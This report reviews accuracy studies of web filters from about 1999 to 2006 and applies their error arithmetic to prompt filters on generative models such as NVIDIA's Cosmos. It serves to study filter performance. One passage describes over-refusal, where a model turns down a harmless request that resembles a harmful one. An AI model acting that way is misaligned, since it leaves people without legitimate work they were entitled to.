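# Internet Filter Accuracy Studies and What They Predict for Prompt Blocklists on Generative Models

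## How web filters and prompt filters work, and how their errors are counted

A web filter is software that decides whether a user may open a web page. Companies began selling web filters in the 1990s to families, employers, schools and libraries, mostly to block pornography. Text and image generators now have similar filters for prompts, the text a user types to tell the model what to produce. A prompt filter can block a request before the model produces anything. Some prompt filters match words against a list, as the earliest web filters did. Others are classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled examples to sort new text into permitted and forbidden.

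Web filters and prompt filters can both block material they should allow and allow material they should block. Researchers, litigants and journalists spent years measuring both errors in web filters before prompt filters existed, so their results can help predict how the newer systems will err. How far to trust those predictions depends on how similarly the two kinds of filter work and on whether the people counting errors were counting the same thing, which they often were not.

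### How a web filter gets its list

The simplest design is the keyword filter, which blocks any text containing a listed word or phrase. *Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006), a survey of filter studies for the Brennan Center for Justice, collected the better-known failures of this design. Filters blocked sites for Middlesex County and Beaver College. A program called CYBERsitter blocked an Amnesty International news item over the phrase "least 21", from a sentence about at least 21 people killed or wounded in Indonesia. *A Critique of Filtering* (Haselton, 2002) reports that the filter Cyber Patrol blocked a page about Cyber Patrol by a friend of Haselton's named Frank, because the name contains "ank". That fragment was on the program's list of dirty words, apparently as short for "spanking". Parents could read the list, and the company had filled it with fragments, presumably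 to avoid offending them.

The leading web filters worked mainly from lists of addresses. Haselton, who ran Peacefire, a website critical of filtering, nevertheless thought the popular picture of a filter blocking pages because they contain the word "sex" was years out of date for these products. They were category filters, in which the company sorts sites into labelled groups and an administrator chooses which groups to block. The four products most discussed in American libraries around 2001 each offered between 30 and 40 categories, from "Adult/Sexually Explicit" to "Motor Vehicles".

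Such a filter does very little at the moment of use, because it relies on ratings that the filtering company made earlier. Resnick described the sequence for one library system in *Bradburn et al v. North Central Regional Library District*. The patron's computer splits the web address into its parts and looks up the numeric address of the machine that hosts the site. The request then passes through a small device in the branch library, which may already hold a recent rating for that page. The rating determines whether the patron sees the page.

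The companies kept that work secret, and much of what outsiders know about it came out in court. Becker (2002) wrote *American Library Association, Inc., et al. v. United States, et al* for three federal judges who had depositions from three of the main vendors. *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* used the same depositions on behalf of the libraries and patrons in the case. The two accounts agree on the main steps.

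The vendors first collected candidate addresses, a step the court called harvesting. Their lists held between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses, at a time when the web had roughly two billion pages and gained about 1.5 million more each day, so they did not try to examine every page. Staff typed keywords into search engines, followed links from directories of sexual sites, went through newly registered domain names, bought lists from other firms and searched their customers' access logs. Crawling software then followed links outward from the pages they had found, with diminishing returns. In Becker's illustration, the links from a first thousand sites might turn up 500 new adult sites and the links from a second thousand only 250. Because search engines read only text, a keyword search could not find a page of explicit photographs with no words on it, or a site that displayed its name only as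 a logo.

Next, the companies used software to sort the pages they had collected. Some of the sorting relied on keyword matching, and some on statistical classification. For the statistical method, a company supplied documents that people had already sorted into categories, and the software weighted each word or other feature by how well it separated those categories. The software then assigned each new page to a category with a certain probability. None of the companies used image recognition at this stage either.

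Human review was the last step, and there were few reviewers. Edelman gives about 40 at SurfControl (the maker of Cyber Patrol), some of them part-time, twelve at N2H2 and eight at SmartFilter. N2H2 expected a reviewer to check about 50 sites an hour. At that pace, twelve people could check 4,800 sites in eight hours if they did nothing else, but reviewers had other duties. One vendor reported that 10,000 to 30,000 pages entered its queue every day. Companies said that a person checked all or nearly all of the entries, which is hard to reconcile with some of the results. For example, Cyber Patrol and Websense both classed www.the-strippers.com, the site of a business that strips varnish from furniture, as a sex site.

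The shortage of reviewers also explains why the blocks were so coarse. A reviewer usually looked at a site's front page, perhaps sampled a few others, and gave the whole site one label. N2H2's product, Bess, put every page of the magazine Salon under "Sex, Profanity" because it ran a regular column about sex. The companies seldom looked at a labeled site again unless someone complained. Blocking by numeric address was coarser still. A hosting company may keep many unrelated websites at one address, and a filter that blocks the address blocks them all. In the extreme case Becker mentions, hundreds of thousands of sites shared an address. A Cyber Patrol representative told the workshop where Haselton spoke that the company had fixed this problem in the versions it sold to schools and libraries. Vendors also blocked translation sites and search engines' stored copies of pages, because patrons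 could use them to read blocked pages.

### The law that put filters in libraries

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which President Clinton signed in December 2000, requires schools and libraries that take certain federal subsidies for internet access to run a "technology protection measure" on their computers. The Act does not cover text, but the measure must block visual depictions that are obscene or child pornography and, when a minor is using the computer, those that are "harmful to minors".

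The products on sale were poorly suited to this because they identified pages by their text and blocked entire pages. Edelman knew of no filter that could remove an offending image and leave the rest of the page. No vendor's category matched the legal definitions, either. Obscenity in American law depends partly on local community standards and on whether a work has serious value, and none of the vendors trained its reviewers to apply the legal tests.

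Libraries, patrons and web publishers sued over the Act's library provisions, but nobody challenged its school provisions. On 31 May 2002, Becker's court struck down the library provisions after an eight-day trial at which both sides' experts presented tests of the leading filters. The judges distrusted most of the experts' figures but were sure that nobody could then build a filter that avoided both substantial overblocking and substantial underblocking.

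The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2003 by six votes to three, as Information Today's *Public Libraries Face Net Filtering Following Supreme Court Decision* (2003) reported. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, likened filtering to a librarian's choice of which books to buy. On wrongly blocked pages, he answered that the Act lets a library switch the filter off when an adult asks. The two other justices in the majority, Kennedy and Breyer, relied on the same provision. The law survived because adults had a way past the filter's mistakes, so the Court did not need to find that the mistakes were few. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexual websites. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the test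 the Court applied did not require the state to choose filtering software instead, even if it was less restrictive and worked as well.

### One prompt through a generative system

A web filter can look up a page that somebody has already rated, but a generative system can't, because its output doesn't exist until the system makes it. Its developers can instead match the prompt against a word list, run it through a classifier, train the model to avoid certain material, or inspect the output. Few systems use all four methods in the same way, and many developers say little about theirs. NVIDIA (2025) discloses more than most in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, which describes a family of models that generate video of physical scenes for developers who train robots and self-driving cars.

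Suppose a user asks Cosmos for a robot arm sorting knives in a restaurant kitchen. The first check is a prompt blocklist, a prompt filter that matches listed words. Software reduces each word of the prompt to its base form, so that "knives" becomes "knife", and compares the results with a fixed list of explicit and objectionable words. A single match rejects the entire prompt, so this one would be rejected if the list contained "knife". Reducing words to base forms lets one entry cover a word's variants. Because the software compares whole words, a harmless word that contains a listed word as a fragment should not trigger a match. However, the software cannot tell which sense of a word the user means.

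For prompts that need more than a word match, NVIDIA adds a language model called Aegis, which it trained to recognise 13 categories of risk. Cosmos rejects a prompt if Aegis places it in any of eleven categories, including violence, weapons, substance abuse, harassment and profanity. The user then gets an error message and no video. Aegis comes in a "permissive" version and a stricter "defensive" version, and Cosmos uses the defensive one. NVIDIA thus accepts more wrong blocks in return for fewer misses, much as a library did when it selected an extra category to block.

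If the prompt passes, it reaches the trained model. The developer may have applied a training-time control, which is a change to the training data or to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) meant to make the model unable to produce certain things or make it refuse to. When a chatbot declines a request in its own words, this kind of training is usually the reason. Such training has its own version of the Frank problem, called over-refusal, in which the system turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The Cosmos guardrail works outside the model, with one stage before it and one after.

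An output filter checks each video after the model generates it. Software turns each frame into a string of numbers that summarises its content, and a small classifier labels the frame safe or unsafe. The filter flags the whole video if any frame is labelled unsafe. NVIDIA trained the classifier partly on frames from its own video collection, which another model had labelled, and partly on videos that Cosmos had generated to cover unusual cases. People checked a portion of the labels.

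Blocking a whole video when any one frame is flagged makes wrongful blocks more likely than the error rate per frame suggests. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand, and errors are independent, a harmless video of 120 frames has a 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11%, chance of being blocked. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors would cluster and the true figure would be lower, though still higher than the rate for a single frame. The rule resembles the treatment of Salon, where one part determined the result for the whole site.

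A separate program finds faces in the video and pixelates any larger than 20 by 20 pixels, which changes the output without blocking it. NVIDIA also employed a red team to attack the system and find its weak points. By the time of publication, the team had tested and annotated more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos. Developers who adopt Cosmos can read how the checks work, but NVIDIA's description of the guardrail includes no error rates.

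### Counting the errors

Every page or prompt a filter checks falls into one of four cells. Each letter stands for the number of items in its cell.

| | Forbidden item | Acceptable item |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks it | a | b |
| Filter lets it through | c | d |

Three measures come out of this table:

- Overblocking rate = b / (b + d), the share of acceptable items that the filter blocks.
- Underblocking rate = c / (a + c), the share of forbidden items that it lets through.
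- Wrong share of blocks = b / (a + b), the share of everything blocked that was acceptable.

The first and third have the same numerator, and people have confused them since the earliest filter studies. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* (Resnick, Hansen and Richardson, 2004) sets out to clarify the arithmetic, using an example that Heins and colleagues retell. Of 100 acceptable sites, Filter A blocks 99, along with 99 forbidden ones. Filter B blocks one acceptable site and one forbidden site.

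| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sites blocked | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Forbidden sites blocked | 99 | 1 |
| Wrong share of blocks | 99/198 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Overblocking rate | 99/100 = 99% | 1/100 = 1% |

Half the blocks are mistakes in both cases, but filter A blocks nearly all acceptable sites, while a user would hardly notice filter B because it blocks almost nothing. The example doesn't specify the number of forbidden sites. If there were also 100 of those, A would have an underblocking rate of 1% and B a rate of 99%.

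A reader who wants to know how much of the web is missing needs the overblocking rate. Someone deciding whether to believe a block notice, or a moderator deciding whether to punish someone for a blocked prompt, needs the wrong share. The wrong share is a flawed measure of the filter itself, because it changes with the base rate, the proportion of all items that are forbidden, even when the filter stays the same.

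The vocabulary in older sources can mislead readers. Becker used "rate of overblocking" for b / (a + b), which is the wrong share, and illustrated it with a program that picks out pictures of dogs. If there are 1,000 animal pictures, 200 of them of dogs, and the program returns 100 pictures, 80 of them of dogs, then it overblocks at 20% in the court's terms. By the definitions above, 20% is its wrong share, and its overblocking rate is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. Both figures are correct, so an advocate on either side could quote the one that suited the case. The underblocking rate is 60% by either definition, since the program missed 120 of the 200 dogs.

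The choice of denominator can also make the underblocking rate look smaller. The court gave the example of 1,010 sites from a library's log, ten of them pornographic, and a filter that blocks eight of the ten and nothing else. The filter misses two of the ten pornographic sites, so its underblocking rate is 20%. One of the government's experts had instead divided the misses by all the sites the filter let through, which in this example gives two out of 1,002, or 0.2%. A filter that blocked nothing would have a rate of only about 1% on that measure, because so few of the sites in the log are pornographic.

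David Burt, a supporter of filters who gave evidence to the COPA Commission, a federal body on protecting children online, used another denominator. He divided wrongly blocked pages by all the pages that users had opened or tried to open, b / (a + b + c + d), and got between 0.019% and 0.073% for three leading products. This figure is close to the overblocking rate when forbidden pages make up a small part of the traffic. But it can't be used to judge how far to trust a block, because a filter can be wrong a few times in ten thousand page views and still be wrong in a large share of its blocks.

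Generative systems apply several checks in sequence, and a prompt has to pass them all. If the checks err independently, the underblocking rate of the whole chain is the product of the separate rates, because a forbidden prompt gets through only when every check misses it. The chain's overblocking rate is 1 − (1 − o₁)(1 − o₂)…, where o₁, o₂ and so on are the overblocking rates of the separate checks. Two checks that each overblock 2% and underblock 30% would together overblock about 4% and underblock 9%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a prompt that avoids a listed word may well get past a classifier too. If the two checks made exactly the same mistakes, adding the second would change neither rate. Still, a prompt filter's own underblocking rate can overstate the danger from the whole system, because the model may refuse a prompt the filter missed, or the output filter may catch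 the result.

None of these formulas determines whether an item should be blocked. A researcher can judge a blocked page against the vendor's category, the library's own policy or the legal definition of obscenity, and the same block can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Heins and colleagues considered this problem serious enough that they preferred describing what filters block to reporting percentages. They also objected that websites are not interchangeable, since even a 1% error rate matters to a reader who needed one of the blocked pages or to the person who published it. That is a good reason not to call a filter harmless because its error rate is low, but a weaker reason to abandon rates, because examples alone cannot show which of two filters is more accurate.

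## Tests of web filters on chosen lists of pages

Testers can measure both kinds of error by collecting pages that a filter should block and pages it should allow, running the filter over them and counting the mistakes. They have to search for the pages that should be blocked, because a random sample of the web contains very few. Six of the main tests of this kind date from about 1999 to 2003, and their percentages differ. In 2001, testers reported that one product blocked 20% of pornographic sites and another blocked 95%.

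Christopher Hunter ran one of the earliest of these tests for his thesis, *Filtering the Future?*. American courts had overturned two laws against indecent material online, partly because filters seemed a less restrictive alternative, and Hunter wanted to know whether filters were good enough to serve as one. He classified the content of a set of websites, some drawn at random and others chosen deliberately, and compared his judgments with the decisions of four popular filters. Random sites show how a filter treats ordinary pages, while chosen sites ensure that the test includes enough hard cases. The tests that followed relied on pages or searches that the testers chose.

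### Three government tests in 2001

Australian rules required most internet providers to offer customers an optional filter from an approved list. The country's broadcasting regulator and the nonprofit NetAlert paid the national research agency CSIRO to test 14 of the 24 products on that list. The researchers collected 895 sites in 28 categories and mostly ran the filters at their maximum settings.

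Heins and colleagues report that N2H2 was the best at blocking what the researchers found objectionable. It stopped about 95% of the pornography, 75% of the sites on bomb-making and terrorism and 65% of the racist sites. It also blocked about 60% of the art and photography sites, 40% of those on sex education and 20% of those on gay rights. America Online's "Mature Teen" setting, which CSIRO rated best overall, blocked about 90% of the pornography and 15% of the sex education sites, but only 25% of the bomb-making sites. Two products that allowed only pre-approved sites blocked almost everything in every category. Net Family News' *Australian study on 14 filters' effectiveness* (2002), which summarises the regulator's press release, adds that products whose staff checked the block list tended to be more accurate both in blocking objectionable sites and in allowing others.

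CSIRO did not explain how it found the sites or which ones a filter should block. A filter set to block nudity correctly blocks a nudist site, so the figures for maximum settings combine correct blocks with software errors. The categories were also small, averaging 32 sites each. A result of 20% from 32 sites has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if the sites are a random sample. Large gaps between categories probably reflect real differences, but small gaps between products may not.

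One of the 14 products, Internet Sheriff, was not run at its strictest settings. Its maker set it to block illegal drugs, vilification, offensive material and sexual content, but not other categories, such as nudity. *Comments on Mandatory Filtering and Blocking by ISPs* (2003), a submission by Electronic Frontiers Australia against compulsory filtering, gives results read from CSIRO's bar charts. Internet Sheriff blocked about 91% of the pornography, half the sites on gay rights and politics, 43% of the art and photography sites, 26% of the medical sites and 8% of the sites opposing racism. Strict settings can't explain all of these blocks.

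The second government test came from NetProtect, a European Commission project to build an anti-pornography filter that would work in several languages. Sylvie Brunessaux and colleagues tested ten existing products on 4,449 addresses in English, French, German, Greek and Spanish, of which the team classed 2,794 as pornographic and 1,655 as normal. Some of the normal sites, such as news pages and children's sites, were easy to classify. The team chose others, including sex education sites, gay and lesbian sites, and harmless pages with ambiguous words such as "kitty", because a filter might wrongly class them as pornographic.

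On average, the products blocked 52% of the pornography. They blocked 67% of the English-language pornography, so they must have blocked less than 52% in the other four languages combined. The average overblocking rate was 9%, but the easy pages lowered that average. Overblocking rates by subject were higher and varied widely among the three products that blocked the most pornography.

| | Pornography blocked | Sex education blocked | Gay and lesbian sites blocked | Ambiguous words blocked |
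|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optenet | 79% | 44% | 73% | 43% |
| Cyber Snoop | 65% | 59% | 55% | 29% |
| SurfMonkey | 65% | 22% | 13% | 20% |
| Average of all ten | 52% | 19% | 22% | 13% |

Experts in the American library case argued that a filter which blocks more pornography will also block more harmless pages. Optenet fits that pattern, but Cyber Snoop blocked more than twice as many sex education sites as SurfMonkey while blocking the same share of pornography. The NetProtect team, like CSIRO, tested each product on its strictest profile, usually the one for the youngest children. Many products deliberately block sex education in that profile. The team also had an interest in the outcome because it planned to build its own filter. In its final report, in June 2002, it declared success with a prototype based on Optenet.

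The US Department of Justice paid for the third test while it was defending CIPA in court. Chris Lemmons of eTesting Labs compiled 197 sites that he considered pornographic and 99 acceptable sites that a filter might wrongly block. To find the pornography, he typed "free adult sex" into a search engine, visited some of the results, followed links and searched again with words from the sites he found. The Department chose the settings. It picked the category closest to the law for each of five products, and for N2H2 it also switched on exceptions for educational, historical and medical sites.

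These filters did far better than the ones in Europe. N2H2, SmartFilter and Websense each blocked more than 90% of the pornography, while Cyber Patrol blocked 83% and SafeServer 76%. Websense blocked none of the 99 acceptable sites and N2H2 blocked one. The other three blocked between 6% and 9% of them, including the sites of an abstinence education programme and a razor manufacturer.

### How the list moves the score

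Cyber Patrol blocked 83% of the American list and no more than 55% of the European one in the same year. The testers used different versions of the filter, and one list was in five languages, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from how they picked the pages. Edelman, the libraries' expert in the CIPA case, tried to measure the effect of page selection. He suspected that eTesting had taken most of its pornography from the top of the search results. Filter companies also used search engines to find sites, so they were more likely to have listed the popular ones.

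To check, Edelman collected 795 results for "free adult sex" and ran them through four filters. On average, the filters blocked 86% of the first hundred results and 79% of results 701 to 795. They matched eTesting's reported scores only on the first 50 results. The seven-point drop supports his suspicion, though the lower-ranked results may also have included more pages that were not pornographic, which a filter should allow. Such pages are common in searches for rude words. Three South Carolina librarians ran ten such terms through Google in 2001 and judged 65% of the pages acceptable.

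The choice of harmless pages can also make a filter look more accurate than it is. Edelman objected that eTesting had included only acceptable sites that looked likely to confuse the software, and so had left out the mistakes nobody would predict. Two of his own examples were a fly-fishing outfitter in Alberta and a group called Action for Police Accountability, which all four of his filters blocked. Including many easy pages can also make the error rate look very low. In another NetProtect report, Ana Luisa Rotta found that a text classifier from the company Sail Labs had an overblocking rate of 0.3% overall but 13% on 110 specially collected harmless addresses. The test also included about 5,000 Reuters news articles. Thirteen per cent of 110 is about 14 mistakes, and 0.3% of the combined set is about 15, so nearly all the errors must have come from the 110 addresses, and the news articles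 mainly enlarged the denominator.

A filter's results depend on its settings as much as on the pages tested. In the same year, N2H2's filter blocked about 40% of the sex education sites in CSIRO's test at maximum filtering, but only one of the 99 acceptable sites in eTesting's test with the pornography category and its exceptions turned on.

A chosen list can't show how often a library computer user will encounter an error, because the tester chooses the proportions of easy and hard pages. It can show that an error exists, and it supplies enough forbidden pages to estimate an underblocking rate for pages of that kind. It also allows a fair comparison of two filters, or two subjects, when the pages and settings are the same. The most consistent result of the 2001 tests was a difference between subjects. On both the Australian and the European lists, filters blocked sites about sex education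 and homosexuality much more often than most other harmless material.

### Stricter settings and health pages

*Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, deliberately tested filters at different settings. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published it in December 2002, and the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health charity, paid for it. Resnick later criticised testers for picking whatever sites interested them and recommended choosing pages by a procedure that others could repeat, as this study did. To find pages, the team took common search terms from search engine logs and ran 24 health searches and six pornography searches on six search engines that teenagers used.

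The searches returned 3,987 sites. Two raters split the sites between them, with some overlap, and classed 2,467 as health information, 516 as pornography and 1,004 as neither. Richardson and colleagues then tested six filters common in schools and libraries at three settings, along with America Online's home product. The loosest setting was meant to block only pornography. The middle one added nudity, illegal drugs and weapons, and the strictest added every category that a school or library might plausibly block. The averages below are for the six school and library products. The figures for individual search terms come from the foundation's longer report, as quoted by Electronic Frontiers Australia.

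| Setting | Pornography blocked | All health sites blocked | "Condoms" | "Safe sex" | "Gay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 87% | 1.4% | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 27% | 20% | 24% |
| Strictest | 91% | 24% | 55% | 50% | 60% |

Moving from the loosest to the strictest setting raised the share of pornographic sites blocked by four percentage points and the share of health sites blocked by more than 22 points. In the sample, that was about 20 more pornographic sites and over 550 more health sites. Most of the additional health sites were blocked in the step from the middle setting to the strictest, which blocked perhaps five more pornographic sites and about 470 more health sites. The choice of product mattered much less. At the loosest setting, the filters blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of the health sites.

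Many of the extra blocks were what the settings called for. An administrator who selects a sex education category has asked the filter to block pages about condoms. The table is a fair measure of what a school gives up for a little more protection from pornography, but not of how accurately the companies had sorted sites into their categories. Still, the strictest settings also blocked a federal site on diabetes and the site of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, neither of which seems to belong in any category a school would choose to block. At the loosest setting, which was meant to block only pornography, the filters still blocked about a tenth of the health sites that came up in searches for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay".

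KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), the foundation's summary of the study, concluded that filters could block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, provided they were not on the most restrictive settings. Richardson and colleagues thought that bad spelling and poor search skills were bigger obstacles for teenagers than a loosely set filter. Newspapers emphasized the blocked sites about sexual health. The data support both readings, because the 1.4% average includes topics, such as diabetes, that filters rarely block by mistake. But few schools seem to have used the loose settings on which the foundation's conclusion depended. California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* reported that only one of 20 school and library systems surveyed used the least restrictive setting.

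The study also reported the share of safe-sex sites that at least one filter blocked, which was 33% at the loosest setting and 91% at the strictest. These cumulative figures matter to a publisher who wants every school to be able to open its site. But a student uses only one filter, and at the strictest setting would have found about half of the sites blocked. Heins and colleagues noted that a later commentary presented the cumulative figures as though they described filters in general.

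The study also supports, better than Edelman's test does, the idea that testing filters on lists of pornography makes them look more effective than they are. About 1% of the health search results were pornographic, and at the loosest setting the filters blocked an average of only 62% of those, against 87% of all the pornography. The 1% is only about 32 sites, but raters had checked them, so harmless pages in the sample can't explain the gap. Filters seem to have more trouble catching pornography that a teenager finds by accident than pornography that someone looks for, and preventing accidental exposure was one of the main reasons for having filters.

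### School searches and the 97–99% figure

The largest of the six tests also had the most openly political purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2003), which campaigns for civil liberties online, ran it with the Online Policy Group and published it as *Internet Blocking in Public Schools*. The two groups wrote that their study supplied "more evidence to use in the ongoing legal battle against CIPA".

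The researchers took topics word for word from the official school curricula of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina, entered them into a search engine and kept up to 50 results for each. That gave them 973,215 pages, including duplicates. They tested N2H2's Bess as an unnamed East Coast high school had set it up. They tested SurfControl through a test tool from the company, which had told them the categories schools usually selected. They then read a sample of the blocked pages to see whether CIPA would have required the block.

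Of the sampled blocked pages that the testers could open, CIPA required Bess to block three of 294 and SurfControl to block nine of 324. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported these results as "overblocking rates" of 97% to 99%. In the terms set out earlier, they are wrong shares of blocks, meaning the percentage of blocked pages that CIPA did not require the filter to block. Bess blocked only 3.24% of all the pages, and SurfControl, with its usual school categories, blocked 0.36%, but a reader could easily take the Foundation's figures to mean that a student found nearly every page blocked. Since nearly all the pages were acceptable under CIPA, the overblocking rates in this report's sense, the percentages of acceptable pages blocked, were about 3.2% and 0.35%.

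The 97–99% figure also depends on the standard, because CIPA covers only certain images and schools chose to block much more. Bess put 39% of the pages it blocked under "Free Pages", a category for sites on free hosting services, 21% under "Electronic Commerce", 4% under pornography and 3% under sex. The free pages included a school's list of its community partners. By N2H2's own category definitions, Bess put 79 of 266 blocked pages, or 30%, in the wrong category. The equivalent share for SurfControl was more than half. These error rates are bad for any product that promises human review, and they are a better measure of the software's quality than the 97–99% figure.

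Some of the other headline findings are weaker. The researchers warned that schools with the most restrictive settings will block 70% or more of results, but SurfControl reached that level only with every category switched on, including "Education", which accounted for half the blocks. They thought few schools would do this. They also found that both filters blocked every page on the American Populist movement, but the five pages were copies of one page about National Socialism. In one place they give 87 wrongly categorised pages out of 93 as 78%, but the correct figure is 94%. To find pornography that the filters had missed, they searched the text of the unblocked pages for about 40 sexual words and read the pages that contained at least three. They found nine that CIPA would probably require a school to block. This method could not find a pornographic image on a page with little text, so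 nine is a minimum and can't be used to calculate an underblocking rate.

Even so, the study tested the filters on a large number of pages that nobody chose for being sensitive. Bess blocked about one in thirty of them, but the rate varied widely by subject. On the Massachusetts list, it blocked 5.5% of the results for the arts and 1.8% of those for mathematics. However, search results are not necessarily useful pages. Both filters blocked an unusual number of results for the topic of keeping hands clean, which the researchers attributed to a song called "Hands Clean".

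### Whether later products were better

Electronic Frontiers Australia noted in 2003 that filter companies answered studies like these by pointing out that their products had improved. N2H2 could also point to a way of correcting errors. When Richardson suggested a website where people could check whether filters were blocking legitimate medical information, the company told Woznicki (2002), in *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information*, that it already offered such a service for its own product. CSIRO agreed that filters had improved since they blocked pages about breast cancer, but wrote that "moderately high error rates can be expected", according to extracts that McCullagh (2002) sent to his mailing list in *Australian government publishes censorware effectiveness report*.

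Retesting a filter on an old list is a poor way to tell whether it has become more accurate, because the company may have seen the list. In the CIPA case, Edelman gave the court a list of 6,777 pages that at least one of four filters blocked, drawn mainly from non-pornographic parts of Yahoo's directory. When he retested three of the filters in March 2002, Websense still blocked 76% of the pages it had blocked before, N2H2 55%, and Cyber Patrol only 7%. The judges treated the unblocking as an admission that thousands of the original blocks had been wrong. Cyber Patrol's result may not reflect its accuracy on pages that Edelman had not listed. The Censorware Project, a group opposed to filters, described the same problem in 1999 with a product called X-Stop. Its maker had removed many of the bad blocks that came up in a lawsuit over a Virginia county's libraries, but the group found so many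 new ones that it judged the product no better than a year earlier.

Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Internet Content Filtering and Blocking* (2006) noted that the Australian authorities had published no newer results for the filters on the approved list than CSIRO's from 2001, although companies had since released new versions of most of them. The best evidence for the companies' side is a later Australian trial of filters at six internet providers. According to Computerworld's *Mandatory ISP level filtering report released*, the filters were 78% to 84% accurate at blocking additional categories of content on a list compiled by the testing firm, Enex TestLab. Enex called this an improvement on its earlier tests, but it did not expect commercial filters to reach 100%, because their lists differed and new pages appeared too quickly.

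## Random samples of the web and the effect of rare targets

In 2005 and 2006, Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, designed a study that could show what share of a filter's blocks would be mistakes on the web at large. The tests on chosen lists could not show this. Stark used random samples of the pages that search engines had indexed. Because only about one page in ninety was pornographic, most of the blocks by nearly every filter he tested were mistakes.

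### Stark's study for the Justice Department

The Justice Department commissioned the study to defend the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), a 1998 law that required commercial websites to check visitors' ages before showing them material "harmful to minors". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had challenged the law on behalf of web publishers. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept the law on hold, partly because filters might protect children better, and sent the case back for trial. There, the Department had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. InternetNews' *Court Snuffs Internet Smut Law* describes the Department as seeking proof that filters were ineffective.

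Stark needed a random sample of web pages, so the Department subpoenaed the search companies. Google refused to supply a million addresses and a million queries, citing trade secrets. According to JURIST's *Google search records turnover ruling* (2006), a federal judge ordered it to hand over 50,000 random addresses from its index but no search terms. Stark's lecture notes, *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, also list a million random addresses from the index of MSN, Microsoft's search engine, and about 1.3 billion queries from a week of searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo. The subpoenas excluded anything that would identify users, but Stark still got hate mail from people who thought the government wanted to know what they had searched for.

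A team under Paul Mewett at the consulting firm CRA International then categorised pages by hand. They took about 11,000 from the Google index, 39,999 from the MSN index, the first ten results for a random sample of the week's queries, and the first ten results for each of the 685 most popular queries on a commercial list called Wordtracker. Of the 63,105 pages that worked, the team judged 60,833 to be clean, with no nudity or reference to sex, and 1,382 to be adult entertainment. The other 890 fell in between, including some that showed genitals in an artistic or educational context.

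Stark measured overblocking only on random samples of the clean pages. This excluded the in-between pages and any sex education pages, the kind that filters had blocked most often in the 2001 tests. His overblocking rates therefore cover the pages there was least reason to block, and they would probably have been higher if he had included the rest.

Adult pages made up 1.1% of each index, or about 110 of the 10,009 working pages in the Google sample. Sampling on this scale was expensive, and Howley's *Stark revelations* puts the cost of Stark's report at more than $1 million.

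### Fifteen filter settings

Stark's team tested 15 configurations of 11 products. These five show the range of results on the Google sample.

| Filter and setting | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AOL, Mature Teen | 8.9% | 22.6% |
| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% |
| Cyber Patrol, custom | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Net Nanny, level 2 | 44.0% | 3.3% |
| Norton, custom | 58.4% | 0.9% |

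AOL's filter caught the most pornography but blocked nearly a quarter of the clean pages. Norton's blocked very few clean pages but missed more than half of the pornography. Some of the filters between these extremes made better trade-offs than others. SafeEyes and Net Nanny blocked the same share of clean pages, but Net Nanny missed nearly three times as much pornography. McAfee's Young Teen setting missed about as much pornography as SafeEyes but blocked more clean pages, at 12.4%. SafeEyes also had lower rates of both errors than Verizon's filter, which missed 41.8% of the pornography and blocked 9.4% of the clean pages.

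The Google sample had only about 110 adult pages, so its figures for missed pornography are rough. AOL's 8.9% is about ten pages. The MSN sample had about 400 adult pages and gave similar results for AOL (8.6% of adult pages missed, 23.6% of clean pages blocked) and for most of the other filters. The largest difference in overblocking was for MSN's own filter, whose "Pornography" setting blocked 19.6% of clean pages in the Google sample and 10.3% in the MSN sample.

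### Why most blocks were wrong

The wrong share of blocks follows from three numbers. Let p be the base rate (here, the share of pages that are adult), u the underblocking rate and o the overblocking rate. Out of N pages, pN are adult and the filter blocks (1 − u)pN of those. The other (1 − p)N are clean, if we ignore the few in-between pages, and the filter blocks o(1 − p)N of them. N cancels when we divide, which leaves:

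- Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked = o(1 − p) / [(1 − u)p]
- Wrong share of blocks = o(1 − p) / [o(1 − p) + (1 − u)p]

At a base rate of 1.1%, a sample of 100,000 pages from the Google index would contain 1,100 adult pages and 98,900 clean ones. AOL's filter would block 91.1% of the adult pages (1,002) and 22.6% of the clean ones (22,351). That is about 22 clean pages blocked for each adult page, so about 96% of the blocked pages would be clean. The MSN figures give a ratio of about 23, and Stark's notes give the same range of 22 to 23.

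Even with a much lower overblocking rate of 3.3%, SafeEyes would block 3,264 clean pages and only 922 adult ones, so 78% of its blocks would be wrong. Net Nanny, with the same overblocking rate, would catch only 616 adult pages, and 84% of its blocks would be wrong. Better detection alone would not solve the problem, because a filter that overblocked 3.3% and caught all 1,100 adult pages would still be wrong in 75% of its blocks.

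Clean pages outnumber adult pages by 90 to one, so each percentage point of overblocking adds 989 wrong blocks per 100,000 pages, while each extra percentage point of pornography caught adds 11 correct ones. At its measured detection rate, AOL's filter would have needed an overblocking rate of about 1% for half its blocks to be correct, and about 0.1% for nine in ten. None of the 15 configurations came close to combining that detection rate with so little overblocking. On the Google sample, the formula gives all 15 more wrong blocks than correct ones. On the MSN sample, the only exception is Norton's custom setting, which missed 54% of the pornography. The same arithmetic applies to a prompt filter if forbidden prompts are rare.

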